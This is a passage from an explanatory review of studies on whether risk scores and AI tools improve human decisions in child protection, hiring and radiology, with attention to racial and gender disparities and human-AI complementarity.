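Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This also fits the explanation, but children in these cases were in more danger to begin with, so there was more harm to prevent.

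The score may have helped mainly by reminding teams to think about the family's past, whatever the number was. Grimon and Mills can't rule this out. Their trial varied whether workers saw a score, whereas Lee and colleagues varied which of two scores admissions officers saw and found almost no effect. An experiment that varied both in one agency could separate the effect of the number from the effect of the reminder.

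### Risk and benefit

Another reason for not following the score is that the child in most danger may not be the one whom an investigation would help most. The benefit of an investigation is

benefit = chance of harm without an investigation − chance of harm with one

In an invented example, an agency has time to investigate only one of two kinds of family:

| | Harmed without an investigation | Harmed with one | Children protected |
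|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, agency already involved | 40 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 2 |
| Short history, violent new partner | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10 |

A perfectly accurate risk score would rank the first kind of family higher, but investigating the second kind would protect five times as many children. The Dane County trial raised a similar problem about whose behaviour cash bail would change.

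Something like this may have happened in Colorado. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score, so another investigation may have added little. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams took this into account. But their tests mostly show that teams got better at finding children in danger, who aren't necessarily the children an investigation would help. Measuring the benefit directly would require randomizing investigations.

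The results imply that the investigations became much more useful. The uninvestigated 70 percent of children had an index 0.06 lower, so the investigated 30 percent must have started out about 0.14 worse than their counterparts in the control group. Yet they ended up slightly better, so the average investigation must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm when the team had the score. That is a large improvement from a number that summarizes old records, which is one reason to repeat the trial.

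### Black children and other groups

Without the score, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than for other children. With the score, these gaps were smaller by 62, 82, 80 and 55 percent respectively. None of the reductions is statistically significant by the usual standard, with p-values ranging from 0.10 for girls to 0.55 for Black children. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills later found that this was an error.

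The researchers also considered a policymaker with no prior opinion, who thought every effect from tripling a gap to completely reversing it was equally likely. Given the data, that policymaker should conclude that the score probably did not widen the gaps by ethnicity, gender or income. The data are much less informative about race, because only 170 of the children, about 4 percent, were Black.

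The score seems to have changed which Black children the teams investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score investigated about 69 percent of Black children and 27 percent of other children. This gap of 43 percentage points nearly disappeared when teams had the score. A low score may have corrected a stereotype about how risky Black children's families were.

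However, some groups in that comparison had only about two dozen children. The version of the test that the researchers had registered in advance, which used the full 20-point score, gave a result in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. There was no clear sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, but a sample this small could easily miss such harm.

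### Could the score have decided alone?

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, because the law doesn't allow it. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, and a long history doesn't justify an investigation if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They applied this rule to the control group, whose teams had no score. When the team and the rule agreed, the records show what happened to the child. If the team had investigated a child whom the rule would have skipped, the researchers assumed that skipping the child would have done no harm. If the team had skipped a child whom the rule would have investigated, they assumed that an investigation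 would have helped every such child by the same amount, and they tried a range of amounts.

The assumption about skipped children strongly favours the rule, because it treats every investigation the rule would have cancelled as useless. Teams with the score still did slightly better than the rule, or about equally well if an investigation reduced harm by more than a full standard deviation. The difference was never statistically significant, so the exercise doesn't prove that people and the score together beat the score alone, although more realistic assumptions would probably favour the teams. The rule also ignored the new allegation, and a formula that could use the caller's account might do better.

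A second analysis examined whether teams should have followed the score a little more often, for example by investigating every child with a score of 20. In the control group, children with that score whom the teams did not investigate had an index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so requiring an investigation might have helped them. When teams had the score, the figure was only about 0.1, so the requirement would have helped less. This reasoning assumes that later hospital visits indicate how much good an investigation could have done, and the difference between the two figures is only weakly significant.

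Automating the decision would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children. The estimate of how many more would be investigated needs fewer assumptions than the estimate of harm, because it doesn't depend on the effects of the investigations.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

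Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar 20-point score since August 2016. There, a call worker and a supervisor make the decision, rather than a team. The county's tool also flags a case for investigation if the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, and the worker then needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had replaced some of the formula's inputs with zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether workers followed mistaken advice. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged cases but 57 percent of those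 flagged by mistake.

Workers could still listen to the caller and open the original records, which correctly recorded the missing facts. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer workers, who have never decided without a score, might not do as well.

Workers did not necessarily spot the errors. The fault did not affect cases at random, and the ones it underrated seem to have been unusually serious. More than half of the underrated cases in the 11 to 15 range received services after investigation, compared with 15 percent of the others. Workers might therefore have investigated more of them even without looking at the score.

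The workers still paid attention to the tool. In a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that workers investigated 77 percent of cases that qualified for a flag after the launch, up from 65 percent before, while investigations of other cases fell. Workers also investigated mistakenly flagged cases somewhat more often than similar cases without a flag, and these investigations less often led to services. This is a possible sign of automation bias, but the finding is tentative because there were only 41 such cases.

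### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared Allegheny workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children, but the gap was 9 points when workers decided.

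Interviews suggested that this was because workers considered the whole report and discounted facts they thought the tool weighted too heavily. In a 2022 GroupLens post about the study, one worker dismissed a parent's prison term from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today." Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than workers did, but that workers were aiming at different outcomes, which is another case of the omitted payoff problem.

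The 20-point gap is hypothetical, since the county has never let the tool decide. A county considering such a tool would want to know how its workers decided before they had one. Fogliato and colleagues give figures for all three ways of deciding, comparing cases that involved a Black child with all other cases:

| | Cases with a Black child investigated | Other cases investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
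| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone, same overall rate | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Workers who had the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have alone, but the same gap as workers without it. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that the tool had neither reduced nor increased racial disparities.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 79,725 Allegheny reports made between 2010 and 2019. They found that the Black-white gap in investigations fell by 3.3 percentage points after the launch, from 10.9. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. (Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool.)

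The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fogliato and colleagues had around 23,600 cases, so chance alone could move their estimate of the change by two or three points in either direction. They also compared cases involving Black children with all other cases, not just those involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues had many more cases, but they relied on a comparison over time, so they had to assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. They checked the result for removals using serious abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The estimated effect was similar but only weakly significant. The overall gap in investigations also widened again in later years.

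The gap narrowed mostly in high-scoring cases, where the tool recommends an investigation by default. It fell by 6 points in those cases and stayed down. In Colorado, the score had no default attached, and the change was among low-scoring Black children. The first agency may therefore have reduced disparities by making it harder to overlook high-risk white children, and the Colorado agency by reassuring teams about low-risk Black children.

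Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that the unwarranted disparity in investigations fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. They also measured whether children became less safe, counting a case as a false negative if the agency did not investigate and the child entered foster care within six months. False negatives fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of reports involving white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups.

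### Learning from the agency's own removals

Like the scores, those estimates of safety and unwarranted disparity treat foster care placement as the sign of serious maltreatment. But placement is partly a decision by the agency and the courts, which raises the problem of label bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study by Jason Baron and colleagues in Michigan, where reports about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than those about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If the same was true in Colorado or Allegheny County, a score trained on past removals would overstate the danger to Black children and, as with arrests, later removals would not reveal the mistake.

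Hospital records provide a more independent check. In Colorado, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits suggesting maltreatment, and this held across racial, gender and income groups, so the score was predicting more than the agency's own habits. But a score can rank children correctly within each group and still be too high for one group. Hospital records may also be biased, since some studies suggest that doctors are more likely to suspect abuse when a child is Black.

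De-Arteaga and colleagues mention the worry that a score using past contact with public services could penalize families who have asked for help. The first version of the Allegheny score included use of public assistance as an input, but a later version dropped it.

### What may not carry over

The Colorado agency designed its tool to score history and leave the new allegation to the team, and training before the trial made this division clear. A bail judge who sees a score alongside the same criminal record that produced it has less to add, especially in a five-minute hearing. An agency that included the allegation in the formula might get better predictions but benefit less from what its workers know, because they would find it harder to tell what the score had missed.

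Deciding in teams may also have mattered. A worker who wants to dismiss a score, or use it to avoid responsibility, has to persuade about four colleagues. Grimon and Mills cite research in which groups made better and fairer decisions with AI advice than individuals did. In their own data, larger teams reduced some of the gaps in harm more than smaller ones, but the overall benefit did not clearly depend on team size. The county did not assign team sizes at random, and nobody in the trial decided alone, so the trial can't show how much the discussion contributed.

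The county's population was also 92 percent white, so its results on race are a poor guide to a place like Allegheny County, where about half of reports involve a Black child. Grimon and Mills describe one other trial of a similar tool, by Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues at a different agency. Teams there spent slightly less time on each discussion and changed some of their decisions about whom to investigate. But the pandemic disrupted the trial, and families who were reported again could switch groups, so it couldn't show whether the children were safer.

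## What does the evidence from hiring show?

Missing outcomes are an even bigger problem in hiring than in bail, because employers hire very few applicants. The large American firm that Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied in *Hiring as Exploration* rejected 95 percent of applicants after reading their résumés, and about nine in ten of the people it interviewed never worked there. The firm therefore had no job performance data for more than 99 percent of its applicants. The mid-Atlantic bail court, by contrast, released 83 percent of defendants.

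Because performance data are scarce, firms often train algorithms on their own past choices, such as whom recruiters interviewed or who received an offer. If those choices were biased, the result is label bias. Li and colleagues mention an audit of one résumé-screening model in which being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse helped applicants most.

Research on hiring has the same difficulty. Many studies count someone as a good candidate if they passed the firm's interviews, so a tool can look accurate because it agrees with biased interviewers. Others measure only the quality of the people hired and don't compare groups. For example, managers who often overrode a job test hired people who left sooner, but this finding doesn't show whether they treated groups differently.

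### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that noise in human decisions, which was only a fault in the court studies, can also help an algorithm unlearn a bias. An inconsistent recruiter sometimes interviews people she would usually reject, and the records then show how good those people are.

In an invented example, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two applicants to interview, one from a famous university and the other from an obscure one. Sixty percent of the obscure university's graduates would pass the interview, compared with 30 percent of the famous university's. The recruiter prefers the famous university, but her mood sometimes changes her choice. An engineer trains an algorithm to predict who gets an offer, and counts everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. The table covers 100 such choices by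 a fairly consistent recruiter and 100 by a less consistent one.

| | Consistent recruiter | Inconsistent recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure university: interviewed | 20 | 40 |
| Obscure university: passed | 12 | 24 |
| Famous university: interviewed | 80 | 60 |
| Famous university: passed | 24 | 18 |
| All who passed | 36 | 42 |
| University the algorithm then always picks | Famous | Obscure |
| Would pass if the algorithm chose | 30 | 60 |

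The first algorithm does worse than the recruiter it learned from, because it removes the occasions when she chose well by accident. The second does much better than its recruiter. If *q* is the share of choices that go to the better group, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the pass rates of the better and worse groups, the algorithm corrects the bias when

*q* × *p*₁ > (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

Here that requires *q* to be above one third. The algorithm needs less noise when the difference in quality is larger. But it still underrates the better group. The inconsistent recruiter's records show 24 successes against 18, although the true pass rates differ by a factor of two.

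The argument assumes that the recruiter's inconsistency is unrelated to the applicants' quality. If she made exceptions only for people with brilliant portfolios, their results would exaggerate how good the rest of the group was. The argument also assumes that interviewers are reasonably fair. If they mark one group down heavily enough, the records will stay biased however inconsistently she chooses interviewees.

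An engineer could avoid part of the problem by training only on people who had an interview, since even the consistent recruiter's records show pass rates of 60 and 30 percent. But that doesn't help with a group that recruiters never interview.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested an algorithm of the first kind at a company hiring software engineers. It scored about 40,000 applications and flagged roughly 800 people with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of an offer. A random half automatically got an interview, and the company's human screeners reviewed the other half as usual. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment, so Cowgill could estimate how well candidates did when the algorithm picked them but the screeners would have rejected them.

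About 37 percent of these people passed their interviews. They were 14 percent more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners favoured, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. Those who took the job were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, although the measure, based on lines of code, was crude.

On bias, Cowgill reports that the algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges, and that the gains came mostly from applicants whom recruiters had judged inconsistently. That would support the theory, but the sections on both points are blank in the 2020 draft, so the evidence on bias is much weaker than the evidence on quality. The algorithm could only add interviews in this experiment, so a firm that used it to reject people might get a different result.

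Cowgill also found that screeners agreed with the algorithm's recommendation to interview an applicant in 85 percent of cases when they knew about it, compared with 60 percent when they judged similar applicants without knowing. They had little to lose by agreeing, because these applicants were getting an interview anyway. But if the screeners had kept the final say and behaved the same way, they would have rejected far fewer of the algorithm's choices than they did unaided. Adding the screeners' own ratings to the algorithm's ranking did not improve predictions of who would pass.

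### Choosing applicants to learn about them

Li and colleagues designed an algorithm to explore deliberately, which Cowgill's recruiters had done only by accident. They compared it with a standard algorithm on applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm.

The standard model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and chose the people with the highest estimates. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

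score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12 percent with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has a predicted chance of 10 percent with an uncertainty of 6. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which brings their scores to about 16 and 22, and ranks the second higher because the firm would learn more from interviewing that person. Uncertainty is greatest for applicants whose backgrounds are rare in the firm's records. The bonus shrinks as results come in, and the model will stop selecting applicants from a group that does badly in interviews.

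Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated their choices over the next 16 months, updating the models along the way. Each model selected as many people as the recruiters had.

| | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women's share | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

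Both models chose much better candidates by the firm's own measure. The standard model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring model more than doubled it with only a small loss in quality.

The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because Li and colleagues filled in missing outcomes using applicants with similar recorded facts. This method is more plausible here than in a bail court, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the data lacked. The firm also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been spotting talent that the data missed, the strict ones should have ended up with stronger candidates.

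Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 percent of applicants. The standard model selected them at well below the average rate, and the exploring model selected them at well above it. These raw shares do not measure unwarranted disparity. The measure of quality also depends on the firm's interviewers. Li and colleagues had data on job ratings and promotions for only a small group of employees, and these data gave noisy support for the models.

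No recruiter saw either model's scores. Overrides may be especially harmful to an exploring model, because it learns only if the firm interviews the unfamiliar applicants it recommends. A recruiter who saw an applicant with an unusual background at the top of the list might well think the ranking was a mistake.

### Recruiters and a recommender in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares recruiters alone, an algorithm alone and the two together. The data cover 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, worked on between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a recommender first offers the recruiter a list of 100 candidates. The recruiter then searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 23 people. Recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for the other 21,695.

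The study is about gender bias, which it measures with a parity ratio:

parity ratio = share of women's CVs selected ÷ share of men's CVs selected

If recruiters contact 8 of every 10,000 women and 10 of every 10,000 men, the ratio of women's contact rate to men's is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means that women and men are equally likely to be contacted. To estimate the ratio for the recommender alone, Kaya and Bogers assumed that recruiters had simply contacted the people at the top of its list.

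| Who chose the candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters chose a more balanced set of people from the algorithm's list than its top entries would have given them. Their choices came closest to parity when they also searched for candidates themselves. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm work better together than either does alone.

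The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper reports a statistically significant difference of 0.063 between recruiters with and without the list, but the averages in its table differ by only 0.041. More importantly, recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on how hard the vacancy seemed and which industry it was in. Women are much rarer in some industries than in others, so the vacancies where recruiters used the list may have had different ratios from the rest, whatever the recruiters did.

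The recommender's own lists suggest that this happened. Its full lists averaged a ratio of 0.659 for vacancies where recruiters looked at them and 0.642 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 for vacancies where recruiters skipped them. The same recommender produced both sets of lists, so the difference of nearly 0.05 probably comes from the vacancies. That difference is about as large as the improvement Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining recruiters with the recommender.

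The ratio also compares women and men across every CV available online, whether or not they were qualified for the vacancy. A low ratio could reflect both how few women have trained as electricians and any bias in choosing among electricians. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same job category, recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate than women in about 85 percent of the 87 categories. They didn't report whether using the list changed this gap.

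Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender in its search results, so the study can't show how recruiters would treat candidates whose gender they could see. The recommender may be less balanced because it learned from data collected when recruiters saw names and photos. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired, so the study can't assess the quality of the hires. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

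### When AI conducts the interview

An aid can also collect new information for the person who decides. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardized test, then decided whether to make an offer.

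Of the applicants assigned an AI interviewer, 9.7 percent received an offer, compared with 8.7 percent of those assigned a human, a relative increase of 12 percent. The share of applicants who started work rose by 18 percent, and the share still employed a month later rose by 17 percent. Among people who accepted an offer, those with an AI interviewer were 6 percent more likely to be employed after a month. If recruiters had made more offers by lowering their standards, one would expect more of the new hires to have dropped out.

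The AI asked its questions more consistently and covered slightly more topics. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no fall in the productivity of the people hired, and argue that the AI reduced the noise that comes from having many different interviewers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment also changed whether recruiters judged their own interviews or recordings of the AI's, and they knew which they were judging.

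The main results concern quality, and the evidence on bias comes from a survey. In it, 3.3 percent of applicants with an AI interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 6 percent of those with a human interviewer. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* presents this as a sign that the AI avoided some biases. But only 14 percent of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, and how applicants felt about an interview doesn't show whether recruiters treated women and men equally when making offers.

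*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a decision aid in the usual sense. All 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomized whether recruiters saw the AI's report on each candidate. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the people on both shortlists. About 46 percent of those shortlisted with the report passed, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it.

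That 17.5-point difference has a standard error of 8.5, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company that makes the interviewing system. The result is again about quality, and it covers only candidates willing to talk to an AI. About three quarters of those invited never completed the interview.

Aka and colleagues' 2026 experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, involved about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview with AI scoring cut the number who continued their applications by about half. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to leave, which could matter for bias. The AI's assessments predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than recruiters' assessments did, but they are less useful to an employer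 if good candidates leave before being scored.

One study offers encouraging evidence on bias when people see the score and keep the final say. Avery and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators rated female job applicants lower than male applicants, and that showing the evaluators AI scores closed the gap. The study measured evaluators' assessments, though, and an employer would still have to turn better assessments into equal hiring.

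### Less effort and borrowed bias

A better tool may lead recruiters to check its output less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied this in experiments for a 2022 dissertation at Columbia University and called it "falling asleep at the wheel". According to Kaya and Bogers's summary, experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a higher-quality one.

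A worse tool could lead to better decisions if recruiters check it more carefully. Suppose a tool is correct for 75 of 100 applicants, and a recruiter corrects 15 of its 25 mistakes but adds three of her own, so that she is correct for 87. If she accepts every recommendation from a better tool that is correct for 85, she does no better than the tool. Dell'Acqua's result concerns quality, but a recruiter who has stopped reading applications carefully is also unlikely to notice when a tool's recommendations are unfair to one group.

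In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. The participants' choices shifted towards the candidates the models favoured. Norton (2026) reports in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* that people followed the biased recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

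As in Dane County, some of that agreement would have happened without any advice. The researchers also chose how biased the models were, so the experiment can't show how much harm real tools do, but it does show that human review may let a tool's bias through. Avery and colleagues' result seems to reflect the same tendency in the opposite direction. People who give weight to a score can pick up its bias or lose some of their own, depending on how fair the score is.

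### Tools that employers already use

In May 2026, Stanford University researchers published an audit of one vendor's hiring tool. They followed 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. The tool labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend" and sent the label to the employer.

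The researchers used the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, which flags a job if the tool recommends one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the most-recommended group. About 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants applied for jobs where the tool failed this test for their group. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-recommended group, it would have recommended about 40,000 more of their applications.

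The disparity was no longer visible when the researchers pooled all the jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 70 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the tool recommends half of each group overall, even though Black applicants for finance jobs are at a large disadvantage. The Danish averages, which pool vacancies from every industry, could hide similar differences.

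The Stanford audit provides evidence about bias in a tool's advice, but it has two important gaps. The four-fifths rule compares groups' raw selection rates, so a failure may partly reflect differences in qualifications. The researchers also write that such tools increase racial bias, but they report rates only for the tool, not for employers' decisions with and without it.

Another risk is systemic rejection, in which many employers use the same tool and so reject the same people. If four employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about 6 percent of people who apply to all four will be rejected by all of them. If all four follow one tool that always gives the same answer for each applicant, the figure rises to 50 percent, even though no employer has become stricter. When recruiters at different firms judge applicants differently, a rejected applicant at least has another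 chance. Employers who review the tool's rejections could restore some of that chance, but only if they are willing to disagree with the tool.

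## How often do the two together beat the better one, and what arrangements help?

The Danish study of recruiters concluded that people and an algorithm work better together than either does alone. This is a much stronger claim than that the algorithm helps people. Suppose recruiters alone judge 70 of 100 applicants correctly, an algorithm alone judges 80 correctly, and recruiters who see the algorithm's advice judge 76 correctly. The advice has helped the recruiters, but the firm would have made fewer mistakes by following the algorithm automatically. Complementarity, where the combined process beats both, would require more than 80 correct judgments.

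A court whose judges must decide every case can't let the algorithm decide alone and reach an accuracy of 80, so the only gain that matters is from 70, when judges decide without the aid, to 76, when they use it. A firm that is free to automate would need a reason other than accuracy to keep its recruiters involved.

### A gain over people, a loss against the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online.

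On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI alone did better than people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI.

One study in the collection shows both patterns. Its participants did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

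| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

These averages describe AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Current models beat people at more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, the combination should now beat the better of the two less often in tasks like these. The loss of 0.23 may also be slightly exaggerated, because the better of two measured scores tends to be partly due to luck. Results varied greatly between experiments. The experiments measured performance, such as accuracy or quality, so they don't show whether the combination treated groups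 more equally.

In over 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as a judge does in bail court. Losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose among fixed options. Explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence made no detectable difference on average.

### Experiments that never told people the answer

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the pooled results and found that only ten included outcome feedback, where participants learn the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Participants in those conditions can't find out whether the AI is more reliable than they are, or on which kinds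 of case.

In experiments with feedback, the combination beat the better of the two by an estimated 0.12 standard deviations. Without feedback it fell short by 0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the estimates were further apart, at a gain of 0.3 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

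None of the experiments randomized feedback, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference. The estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on only 24 results. In three studies with suitable data, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that participants moved towards a better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals to learn from, which makes their explanation more plausible.

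Courts would find this remedy hard to copy. A bail judge might well benefit from regular reports on the people she released. But the reports would leave out the people she detained needlessly, so they could make her stricter without making her more accurate.

### More accurate predictions, the same diagnoses

Lack of feedback is probably only part of the problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists used an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's estimated chance of each abnormality, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. The average assessment of five senior chest specialists served as the correct answer for each case.

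The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have raised the AUC to 0.88. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history improved it by 4 percent, so the radiologists could use extra information.

They hadn't ignored the AI either. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to its own. Accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent and fell when its predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

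Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. The first is giving the AI too little weight. Their model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is there divided by the chance that it isn't:

final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (own log-odds)

Correct reasoning sets both the weight on the AI (*b*) and the weight on the radiologist's own opinion (*d*) to 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion. Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but that alone can't make decisions worse, because the radiologist still adjusts in the right direction, just not far enough.

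The second error is that the radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were entirely new. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so she has already taken into account part of what the AI reports. Counting it twice can move her judgment in the wrong direction.

In an invented example, 10 percent of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 40 percent, while the AI's estimate is 20 percent. Because 20 percent is twice the usual rate, she treats it as further evidence of an abnormality and, with the estimated weights, moves up to about 46 percent. But the AI's figure already reflects the shadow. If its estimate is normally 50 percent for patients with a shadow like this who turn out to have the abnormality, then 20 percent is reassuring, and she should have moved down.

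In 22.5 percent of the radiologists' assessments, the AI's prediction supported one conclusion if treated as new evidence and the opposite conclusion after accounting for the overlap. Seeing the prediction made those assessments worse.

The experiment used past cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers, and it measured accuracy as agreement with five specialists, who could be wrong. About 48 percent of the radiologists did better with the AI, roughly what one would expect from an average effect near zero.

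*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) generalizes the point about overlap with a theoretical model. In the model, people who correctly combined their own information with the AI's would always improve on the AI alone. If they neglect the overlap between the two, the AI alone does better than an assisted person once its ability passes a certain level. When the overlap is severe, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person alone.

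Scores achieved very little in courts and apparently more in Colorado. Part of the reason may be that judges read much the same record as the formula, while the Colorado team also had the new allegation.

### Giving each case to one or the other

If people use predictions badly, an organisation could divide the cases between them and the AI instead of asking them to use its predictions. The AI would decide the cases where its confidence is high, and people would decide the rest.

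Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases of one abnormality among the AI, radiologists alone, and radiologists with the AI, assuming that a radiologist costs about $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs society less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to about half, and in most of those the radiologist shouldn't see the AI's prediction. The division that made the fewest costly errors would also save the clinic $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read everything. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI.

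Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested such a division directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants recruited online judged whether statements were true or false, and the AI gave a probability *x* that each was true. If the AI is calibrated, anyone who follows it will be right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. When *x* was close to 0 or 1, participants who saw it were overconfident in their own knowledge and were right less often than this.

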